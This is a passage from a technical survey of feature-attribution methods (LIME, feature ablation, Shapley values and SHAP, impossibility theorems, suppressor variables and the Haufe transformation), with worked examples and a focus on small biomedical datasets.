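6. Read off the slopes of the linear model as the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but for one post LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The scores exposed a shortcut, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

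For numerical tables, LIME's default software adds a step that changes what the scores mean. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software divides each feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. It then draws random bins and values, and codes a feature as 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the original input and 0 if not. A gene's score therefore estimates how much the output changes, on average, when the gene's activity stays in its present bin instead of moving to another, which is not a slope in the usual sense. The scores do not change while a patient's values stay within their bins, but they can change completely when one value crosses a boundary.

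Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that if the model is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to its coefficients, and a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero, apart from sampling noise.

### Kernel width and sampling error

The function that sets the weights is the kernel, and its width $\nu$ determines which samples count as near. In the tabular software, a sample that differs from the original in $k$ bins gets the weight $\exp(-k/(2\nu^2))$. The default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, as *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports. With $d$ features, a sample that differs in every bin gets

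$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{2\cdot\frac{9}{16}d}\right)=e^{-8/9}\approx 0.41.$$

With LIME's default settings, samples that have nothing in common with the original still get 41% of the maximum weight, regardless of the number of features, so the explanation is hardly local.

LIME can miss locally important features when it samples from a wide neighbourhood, as Zhang, Song and colleagues showed in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They generated data with eight features, used a decision tree to divide the data into six regions, and let a different set of three features determine the label in each region. They then trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions instead of those that matter inside them. For one of these points, LIME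 recovered the local features when it sampled from a range ten times narrower, so the forest had learned them but LIME had missed them with the wider range. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that at some neighbourhood widths, LIME gives a score of zero to a feature that the model uses.

Narrowing the kernel has a cost, because fewer samples then carry any weight. A standard measure of how many equally weighted samples a weighted set is worth is

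$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_z\pi(z)\right)^2}{\sum_z\pi(z)^2}.$$

Suppose LIME makes 5,000 copies of an input with 20 parts and removes each part with probability one half. Under the kernel above, the copies are equivalent to about 1,560 equally weighted samples at a width of 1, but only about one at a width of 0.5. *GLIME* (2023) attributes much of LIME's instability to the tiny weights that a narrow kernel gives most samples, which also let the penalty on large slopes dominate the fit. GLIME instead draws samples near the original, and one version converges to the same limit as LIME with far fewer samples.

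*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes other variants. One, OptiLIME, searches for a width that balances fit and stability. Another, DLIME, replaces the random copies with clusters of real data, so it gives the same scores every time.

To measure the sampling error, researchers run LIME several times on the same input and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten runs on each of 100 images gave an average agreement of 0.889 for the top ten superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sampling error was modest in that setting. Using more perturbed copies of the input would reduce it further, but would not reduce the changes that come from retraining the network, which a later section covers.

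### Feature ablation and Shapley values

Feature ablation replaces one feature with a reference value and records the change in the output:

$$\phi_i=f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i\text{ replaced}).$$

Ablating one input at a time measures a real change in the network's output without any linear approximation, but the scores need not add up to anything meaningful. For $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a reference value of zero, removing either input leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, yet removing both lowers the output to 0. A network that can use either of two similar genes could give both a low ablation score for the same reason.

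The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, deals with this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

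The bracket is the change when feature $i$ is added to those in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the example with the maximum, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores one half. Deng and colleagues write ablation and Shapley values as one formula with different weights. Ablation puts all the weight on the case where every other feature is present.

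For each order in which features are added, the changes in output add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none, so Shapley values have completeness. Shapley proved that his is the only rule with this property that also treats interchangeable features alike, gives zero to a feature that never changes the output and satisfies the linearity axiom. The proof takes the value function $v$ as given, so it does not determine how to run a network with features missing, and that choice can change the scores a great deal.

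Exact computation needs $v$ for every subset, which means about a million subsets for 20 features. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes several approximations. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to altered inputs, as LIME does, but gives a subset with $k$ features present the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

With these weights, a fit to all subsets gives the exact Shapley values, but the software uses a sample of subsets, which adds random error. DeepSHAP is faster, but Sarpong and Commey describe it as a heuristic for complex networks. Approximation error may therefore be one reason DeepSHAP's rankings agreed weakly with those of other methods in Šarčević and Frid's study of depression.

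### What stands in for an absent feature

The usual choice is to take the absent features from real cases, called the background sample, regardless of the values of the features that are present. For a background of $m$ cases $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(m)}$, this gives

$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $\bar S$ contains the absent features. The alternative is conditional replacement, which averages only over cases that are compatible with the features present:

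$$v(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right].$$

Independent and conditional replacement give the same scores if the features are independent. Suppose that $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, that both average zero, and that the network computes $f=x_1$. At $(1,1)$, independent replacement gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, which correctly reflects what the network uses. Under conditional replacement, knowing either input determines the output, so each scores one half. This is why conditional replacement gave body mass index a nonzero score in Chen and colleagues' mortality model, although the model did not use it.

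Specialists disagree about which version to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost every use, because using conditional scores confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland instead prefer the conditional version for risk management, because independent replacement runs the model on combinations of values that never occur.

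Small samples make both versions less reliable. Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Even a simple Gaussian estimate for 1,000 genes has 500,500 variances and covariances, far more than a few hundred patients can determine. Independent replacement avoids this step but relies on the network's outputs for unrealistic inputs, and a small training set does little to constrain those outputs. LIME has the same weakness because its original implementation draws each feature separately from its own distribution (*Regional Explanations*, 2026). Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey also review, built models that discriminated on real cases but not on artificial ones, so LIME and SHAP did not reveal the discrimination.

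### A worked example: the product of two inputs

Let $f=x_1x_2$, where each input is −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common. The output is 1 if the inputs match and −1 if they differ. The prediction to explain is $f(1,1)=1$.

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient is $(1,1)$. It correctly predicts that flipping one input, a step of −2, lowers the output by 2. It predicts that flipping both inputs lowers the output by 4, but the output does not change.

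For Shapley values with the four combinations as background, the average output is $v(\varnothing)=0$. Fixing $x_1=1$ leaves $x_2$ equally likely to be 1 or −1, so $v(\{1\})=0$, and likewise $v(\{2\})=0$. With both inputs present the output is 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,[0-0]+\tfrac12\,[1-0]=\tfrac12,$$

and $\phi_2$ is the same. The scores divide the output's excess over its average equally between the inputs, although neither input achieves anything alone. Feature ablation with the same background gives each input $1-0=1$, which is the whole excess twice over.

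A linear model $a+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ fitted with equal weights to all four points has the slope

$$\beta_1=\frac14\sum x_1\,(x_1x_2)=\frac14\sum x_2=0,$$

because $x_1^2=1$. The second slope is also zero. Averaged over the four points, raising $x_1$ helps as often as it hurts.

| Method | Scores | What the scores measure | Additive function with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | The effect of a small change in one input | $x_1+x_2-1$ |
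| Feature ablation | 1, 1 | The average loss when one input becomes random | $x_1+x_2-1$ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | A share of the output's excess over its average | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
| Equal-weight linear fit | 0, 0 | The average effect of each input over all four points | 1 |

Each score is correct for what it measures, but none shows whether inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Every function in the last column is additive, outputs 1 at $(1,1)$ and gets the same scores there as the product does, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell it from the product.

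The kernel width connects some of these answers. Suppose each flipped input multiplies a sample's weight by $q$, so that the four points have weights 1, $q$, $q$ and $q^2$. Both slopes are then

$$\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

With a very wide kernel, $q$ is close to 1 and the slopes are close to 0. With a very narrow kernel, $q$ is close to 0 and the slopes approach the gradient. At $q=1/3$, the slopes equal the Shapley values. A LIME user could therefore report any score between 0 and 1 for this prediction by changing the kernel width.

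Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits, and that would help here, because the equal-weight fit explains none of the variation in the output. A poor fit is a warning, though it does not distinguish an interaction from a curved effect of a single feature. A direct test compares four outputs:

$$f(1,1)-f(-1,1)-f(1,-1)+f(-1,-1)=4.$$

This difference is zero for any additive function. Comparing explanations of different inputs can also reveal that a function is not additive. In an additive model with a fixed background, the exact Shapley value of $x_2$ would depend only on $x_2$. Here it changes to −½ at $(-1,1)$, although $x_2$ has the same value as before.

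### Noise from a small background sample

The same example shows how much the scores depend on the background. If the background is a single case, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 2 when that case is $(-1,1)$ and 0 when it is any of the other three. The average is still ½, but the standard deviation is about 0.87. Averaging over $m$ randomly drawn cases reduces the standard deviation to $0.87/\sqrt m$, which is 0.27 for ten cases and 0.09 for a hundred. With ten cases, the difference between the two inputs' scores has a standard deviation of 0.45, almost as large as the scores, so either of two equally important inputs could easily rank higher.

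Explaining more patients does not average this error away if they all share one background. In an additive model $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m f_i\bigl(b^{(j)}_i\bigr).$$

The second term is the same for every patient, so averaging over thousands of patients does not reduce its error. Repeating the calculation with different background samples shows how large the error is. If a study has only 40 patients, using all of them as the background removes the arbitrary choice of cases, but the 40 may still differ from the population.

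### Additive explainers on additive models

Scores can be wrong because the network is not additive or because the method estimates them badly. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) studied the second problem by applying additive methods to models whose true contributions they could calculate. Each model was a sum of separate terms. When a term contained interactions between features, they added up those features' scores and compared only the total with the term's true contribution.

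They began with 2,000 random formulas of 2 to 1,024 features and drew every feature independently. They also trained additive models on four real datasets: house prices in Boston, criminal reoffending (COMPAS), home-equity loans (FICO) and small images of handwritten digits (MNIST). On the first three they trained a generalised additive model (a sum of smooth curves) and a sum of small neural networks. For the digits they used a convolutional network whose units each took only two pixels as input. They left the explanation methods mostly at their default settings, with 5,000 samples and no binning for LIME and a background of 100 summary points for SHAP. SHAP here means KernelSHAP, and SHAPR is a version that estimates conditional replacement.

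The table gives the average cosine distance between the estimated and true contributions, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
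| FICO, smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Two other methods in the study had errors between 0.27 and 0.96. On the random formulas, the errors of all five methods generally grew with the number of features and interactions. The methods' averages cover different sets of these formulas, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of them, LIME for 39% and SHAPR for 40%. LIME's average error fell as features were added, but only because it failed to produce explanations for the harder formulas.

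LIME can give inaccurate scores even when the model is additive. It fits straight lines, and the true contributions could be curved. The test also multiplied each slope by the feature's value to get a contribution, which is wrong for a curve even if the slope is exact. For $x^2$, this gives $2x\cdot x=2x^2$, twice the true contribution. The width of the neighbourhood and the random samples add further error.

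SHAP's low errors need a different interpretation, because exact Shapley values would pass this test perfectly even on models with interactions. The scores of the pooled features sum to their joint contribution minus its background average, and Carmichael and Scheirer added that average back. They estimated it from the same background data, so most of the background noise should cancel too. The error of 0.049 on the digits, where there were 120 pixels to score, therefore probably comes from approximation, such as using only a sample of subsets. For the product $x_1x_2$, two scores of one half would count as exactly right. The experiment shows that KernelSHAP can calculate Shapley values accurately, but it doesn't test whether they describe an interaction well.

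The features in the random formulas were independent, so the correct attributions are the same whether features are replaced independently or conditionally. SHAPR still did substantially worse than SHAP, most likely because it had to estimate dependence between features when there was none.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods that best reproduced a model's output gave the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation between fit and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that the individual contributions are accurate.

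### What a report of the scores should state

Because so many settings affect the scores, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish them. They recommend that researchers first identify the model and the exact output being explained, since a probability and the raw score behind it can have different attributions. Researchers should then define the features, including any grouping, and state whether the scores are signed, absolute or rescaled. Next, they should give the baseline or background sample, the rule for replacing absent features, and how the method chose its subsets or samples. The checklist also includes the axioms the method satisfies, the number of samples, the seeds and an estimate of the random error.

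The remaining items concern evidence: a check that the scores depend on what the network learned, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply to the data. One example entry, for a credit-risk model with 14 features, specifies that features are replaced independently with values from 1,000 reference records. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

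For LIME, the items on sampling should cover the kernel width, the binning and the quality of the local fit. For SHAP, they should cover the size of the background sample and how much the scores change when the researcher draws a different one. None of the ten items covers whether a retrained network would give the same ranking, and Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem. A study with few patients could therefore complete the checklist and still publish a ranking that would change substantially if the network were retrained.

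## What an attribution score cannot tell about the model's behaviour

Even if a study computes its Shapley values exactly and reports every setting on the checklist, a doctor cannot conclude from a positive score for a patient's blood pressure that slightly lower blood pressure would lower the predicted risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024, first released in 2022) that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing on questions of this kind.

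### Reading a score as a test

The theorem is about how the output changes when one feature changes near the input. For an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a small distance $\delta$, the output either rises when feature $j$ increases by $\delta$ or does not. A researcher who has only the scores needs a rule $h$ that turns them into a probability of answering "it rises". A simple rule would be to answer "it rises" whenever feature $j$ has a positive score, but a more complicated rule could combine all the scores.

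Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the output does rise, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it does not. Both are worst cases over the functions that the network might compute:

$$\text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\text{ rises}}h(\phi(f,x)),\qquad \text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\text{ does not rise}}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f,x))\bigr].$$

Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which sum to 1. The theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method, every rule satisfies

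$$\text{Sens}(h)+\text{Spec}(h)\le 1.$$

A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 therefore has a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than random guessing. The same limit applies when attribution is used to find spurious features, where the researcher asks whether the output responds to a feature at all, and for recourse, where a person refused a loan asks what to change to get a different decision.

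"Complete" has its usual meaning here: the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. "Linear" refers to the linearity axiom,

$$\phi(f+g,x)=\phi(f,x)+\phi(g,x).$$

If an attribution method satisfies the linearity axiom and a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score is the attribution of its own function. The axiom is a property of the method, so it holds even when the network is not locally linear. For example, the plain gradient satisfies it for every differentiable network, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, but the gradient can still poorly describe the behaviour of a network whose output curves sharply near the input.

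The theorem limits how much anyone can infer from attribution scores that are complete and linear. It does not show that these two properties are incompatible, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. Some summaries make it sound like a conflict between axioms. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate result about rankings of correlated features, which a later section covers.

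### Two functions with the same score

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline 0, and compare

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & x\le 0.5\\ 2-x & x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

The function $g$ rises to 1.5 at $x=0.5$ and falls to 1 at $x=1$. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for both $f$ and $g$. Integrated Gradients computes this score by averaging slopes. The slope of $f$ is 1 throughout, while the slope of $g$ is 3 on the first half and −1 on the second, which also averages to 1.

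Raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.9. A rule that uses only the score must treat both functions the same way. If it outputs "it rises" with probability $p$ at a score of 1, its sensitivity is at most $p$ because of $f$, and its specificity is at most $1-p$ because of $g$. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which is the theorem's result for this case.

The same argument holds for any score, not only 1. Whatever the function's behaviour near the input, a researcher can change the function elsewhere so that its output at the baseline gives any chosen score. For someone who already knows the prediction $f(1)$, the score adds only the output at the baseline, which doesn't determine how the function behaves between the input and the baseline.

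A score of zero can also mislead. A function that rises from 0 to 1 at $x=0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$ gets a score of zero, although its slope at the input is −2, so a scientist who discarded every gene with a zero score could discard one that strongly affects the network's output.

The linearity axiom extends this argument to models with several features when the model is a sum $\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, because Integrated Gradients and SHAP then both score feature $j$ from $f_j$ alone. If one term is $f$ and the baseline is zero, replacing $f$ with $g$ reverses the model's response to that feature but leaves every score unchanged.

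### What the theorem requires

The argument requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, since otherwise the score would measure a change within it. It also requires the class of possible functions to be rich enough to include functions that have the same scores but behave differently near the input.

Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. For example, a network with two ReLU units computes $g$ exactly for inputs above zero, as $3\,\text{ReLU}(x)-4\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. A linear model does not meet the assumption, because its score is the slope times the distance from the baseline, and dividing by that distance recovers the slope.

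The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because it is not complete. By definition, the gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change, and it distinguishes $f$ from $g$, whose slopes are 1 and −1. It can be wrong about a change of fixed size, because a function can have a slope of 1 at the input, peak just beyond it and fall below its starting value by the time the feature has increased by $\delta$. The large errors of attribution patching on fact recall show that the gradient can also be wrong in practice for steps of realistic size.

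The theorem is also a worst-case result, which is its main limitation as a guide to practice. It rules out a guarantee but does not show that the scores are usually misleading. If a network's output moved steadily in one direction between the baseline and the input for nearly every patient, the sign of the score would nearly always be right. But nobody knows how often networks trained on a few hundred patients behave this way.

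### Running the model instead

To find out whether a higher value of one feature would raise the prediction, a researcher can change that feature, run the network again and compare the outputs, without using attribution scores. In the example above, one extra run at $x=1.1$ distinguishes $f$ from $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is defined, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

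The number of model runs needed depends on whether features are changed one at a time or together. Testing ten values of each gene in Yap and colleagues' tissue network, with the other genes held fixed, would take about 190,000 runs for one sample, which is feasible for a network of that size. But changing one gene at a time misses interactions, as in the earlier example of the product of two inputs. If the features vary together, the number of runs needed to cover the neighbourhood grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten values for each of 10 features make 10 billion combinations.

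Repeated queries also require an assumed limit on the slope of the output, because without one, any finite set of runs can miss a narrow spike between two tested values. If the slope never exceeds $\alpha$ and the tested values are $s$ apart, the output between them can differ from the nearest tested output by at most $\alpha s/2$.

Even a thorough set of runs settles only what the network does, which it may have learned from noise in a small training set.

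### When a local explanation is informative

Bilodeau and colleagues fix a question and ask whether the scores answer it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, drop the fixed question and ask whether an explanation narrows down the function at all. Their definition starts from what the researcher already knows, which they express as a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the model might be. They then compare two smaller sets:

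$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

One set of functions contains every function that agrees with the model's prediction at the input $x_0$. A second set contains only those that also have the same explanation $\mathcal E$. The explanation is informative if the second set is strictly less complex than the first.

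They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$ and give each a label $\sigma_i$ of −1 or 1 by tossing a coin. The Rademacher complexity is

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right].$$

For $n=1$ this has a simple meaning. The coin picks out either the highest or the lowest output that the class allows at a random input, so

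$$R_1(\mathcal F)=\tfrac12\,E\left[\sup_g g(x_1)-\inf_g g(x_1)\right],$$

which is half the average range of possible outputs. An explanation is then informative if it narrows the range of what the model might predict for other inputs.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without being informative. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that just repeats the prediction $f(x_0)$, which is perfectly faithful but excludes no functions beyond those the prediction already excluded. An explanation can also exclude a few more functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives a constant output in each, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Observing a zero gradient at $x_0$ excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly there, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as the full set.

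Besides gradients and SHAP, they study anchors, which are rules such as "age above 60 and pressure above 140" that mark out a box of inputs with mostly the same predicted class, and counterfactuals, which are inputs with a different predicted class. A strong counterfactual is the closest such input, while a weak one is any such input that a search happens to find. The results follow a pattern:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
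|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

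For gradients, the proof resembles the two-function example. Given any function that fits the random labels, we can reshape it inside a ball around $x_0$ so that its gradient at $x_0$ matches the model's. The ball can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the fit doesn't change. To rule this out, we have to limit how quickly the slope changes as well as how steep it is.

The gradient can be uninformative even when a function is almost linear. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a straight line but may have steep ripples. The gradient at a point then reflects the ripple there rather than the function's overall shape.

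The result for SHAP is more surprising, because Shapley values depend on outputs far from $x_0$. With 20 features, they give 20 equations in more than a million unknown averages. For continuous features, the scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. Random inputs almost never share one, so a deep enough tree can assign any label to a tiny box around each random input and adjust its output elsewhere to restore the average, without changing any of the scores.

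The same result holds when the model is a sum of one-feature trees of any depth. In this additive case, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, as in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests. A set of scores can therefore be exactly right about one prediction and still carry no information about other inputs. The proof is for trees, but the argument probably extends to large networks, because they can approximate the same boxes.

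Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple functions. If two genes always have equal activity, the networks $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ give the same prediction for every patient, yet SHAP with independent replacement assigns importance to a different gene for each network. The difference comes entirely from combinations of values that no patient has. Günther and colleagues prove a version of this for functions that are constant on the cells of a grid.

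Anchors without exceptions and strong counterfactuals are informative for every class in the table because each describes a whole region where the model predicts the same class. For an anchor, that region is the box. For a strong counterfactual, it is all inputs closer to the original input than the counterfactual is. Practical software rarely finds a strong counterfactual, because it searches for a nearby input with a different predicted class and cannot confirm that none is closer.

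### Restricting the class of functions

One response to these negative results is to change the axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as overly restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds a model's attributions from those of simple functions that equal 1 in some region and 0 outside it. Dropping completeness takes a method outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but that is not enough to make its attributions informative. The plain gradient is not complete either, and it is uninformative when the model class contains all differentiable functions.

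Restricting the functions works better, and the one-feature example shows how. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score $\phi$ is the average slope between them. Suppose the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance (the constant called $L$ in the section on gradients). The slope at a point $t$ then differs from the slope at 1 by at most $\beta(1-t)$, and averaging over $t$ gives

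$$\left|\phi-f'(1)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{2}.$$

A score of 1 therefore implies that the function is rising at the input whenever $\beta<2$. The function $g$ is no longer a counterexample, because its slope jumps from 3 to −1, which is impossible for any finite $\beta$. For a baseline at distance $D$, the score must exceed $\beta D^2/2$ to support the same conclusion, so doubling the distance quadruples that threshold. With several features, interactions between them add further error.

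The limit $\beta$ on curvature has to be tight to be useful. Suppose a one-feature function has a slope between -1 and 1 everywhere, and its gradient at $x_0$ is zero. At a distance of 0.1 from $x_0$, knowing only the prediction at $x_0$ leaves a range of width 0.2 for the output. If $\beta=1$, also knowing the gradient narrows the range to 0.01. If $\beta=100$, the slope can climb from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.01, and the range only shrinks to 0.19. The gradient is informative by the definition in both cases, but it adds very little in the second. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition shows whether an explanation carries information, but not how much. They also point out that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a class of functions with limited curvature can still be complex.

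When there are few samples, fitting the training data restricts the class of functions very little. A differentiable function can still vary as freely between the training points, so the argument about gradients still applies to the class of all functions that fit the data. Limiting the model's size or curvature restricts the class more, but it may reduce accuracy, as it did when Bhusal and colleagues trained networks to respond less to small distortions.

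The alternative is to add information to the explanation without restricting the class of functions. Günther and colleagues propose reporting a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$ along with the gradient, with a guarantee that within distance $r$ of the input the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. They prove that such locally stable gradients are informative for all differentiable functions with limited slope. They argue that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation, including under the European Union's AI Act, unless a developer establishes that the gradient is locally stable in this sense or that the model is simple.

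One objection is that a local explanation is only meant to give the reasons for one decision, not to reveal the rest of the function. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its scores by probing the model at other inputs, so the scores ought to carry some information about the model's behaviour there. This reply is persuasive for the doctor with the blood-pressure score, who is asking about a nearby input. It is less persuasive for a user who wants only an account of how the output at $x$ differs from the output at the baseline, which a complete method does provide.

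Both sets of results also treat every function in the class as possible. Training may strongly favour smooth functions, in which case scores would be informative more often than the theorems guarantee, but someone has to check this for the network in question. That would be hard for outsiders. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who see only a model's decisions and its provider's explanations, and who pool them to look for inconsistencies. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries such an audit needs, and this number can be prohibitive when there are many features.

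## Features the model uses that carry no information about the target

Reading a model's weights can mislead a scientist even when the model is linear, perfectly accurate and completely understood. Suppose we want to predict a quantity $z$ from two measurements,

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d,$$

where $z$ and $d$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two recording channels. One picks up the brain signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat.

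The heartbeat channel $x_2$ cannot predict $z$ on its own. The best linear prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. But the model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so anyone who takes a large weight as a sign of brain activity would conclude that both channels contain equal amounts of it.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction because the model can use it to cancel noise in another input. A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in channel 1, yet the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

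Suppressors can easily occur in medicine. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a good model will subtract the part that age explains. Age will therefore get a substantial weight, even though age alone carries no information about who has the disease.

### How attribution methods score a suppressor

For a patient with $z=1$ and $d=2$, the measurements are $x_1=3$ and $x_2=2$, and the model predicts 1. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and Shapley values with independent replacement all give $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of −2. If the measurements follow normal distributions, the mean absolute score of $x_2$ over many patients is 71% of that of $x_1$.

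Shapley values with conditional replacement take the correlation into account, but they don't remove the problem. Knowing only $x_1$, the expected output is $x_1/2=1.5$. Knowing only $x_2$, it is 0. The score of $x_2$ is therefore

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,[0-0]+\tfrac12\,[1-1.5]=-0.25,$$

and $x_1$ gets 1.25. Over many patients, the mean absolute score of $x_2$ is now 45% of that of $x_1$.

The suppressor still gets a score because it carries information about $z$ once $x_1$ is known. Among patients with $x_1=3$, a higher heartbeat reading means a lower $z$, since the two must sum to 3. Here $x_1$ is a collider, a variable that two others influence, and holding a collider fixed makes its causes appear related. *cc-Shapley* (2026) therefore describes suppression and collider bias as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

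### The Haufe transformation

Haufe and colleagues' remedy reverses the direction of the question. The weights describe how to combine the measurements into a prediction, whereas a scientist usually wants to know how strongly the predicted signal appears in each measurement. The covariance of each input with the prediction answers this. Since $f=z$,

$$\text{Cov}(x_1,f)=\text{Cov}(z+d,\,z)=1,\qquad \text{Cov}(x_2,f)=\text{Cov}(d,\,z)=0.$$

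The result, $(1,0)$, correctly shows that only $x_1$ contains the signal. In general, let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, $W$ the matrix of weights and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ the covariance matrix of the model's outputs $\hat s=W^\top x$. The Haufe transformation is

$$A=\Sigma_x\,W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

In the example the output has variance 1, and

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

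Each column of $A$ is an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign of one extracted signal in every input.

The transformation assumes that the model is linear and that each measurement is a sum of underlying signals at fixed strengths, plus noise. The second assumption is reasonable for electrodes on the scalp, because electrical fields add, but it may not hold for gene activity. Covariance also detects only linear relations. For the product $x_1x_2$ from the section on Shapley values, each input has zero covariance with the output, so the transformation would give both inputs a score of zero even though they determine the output.

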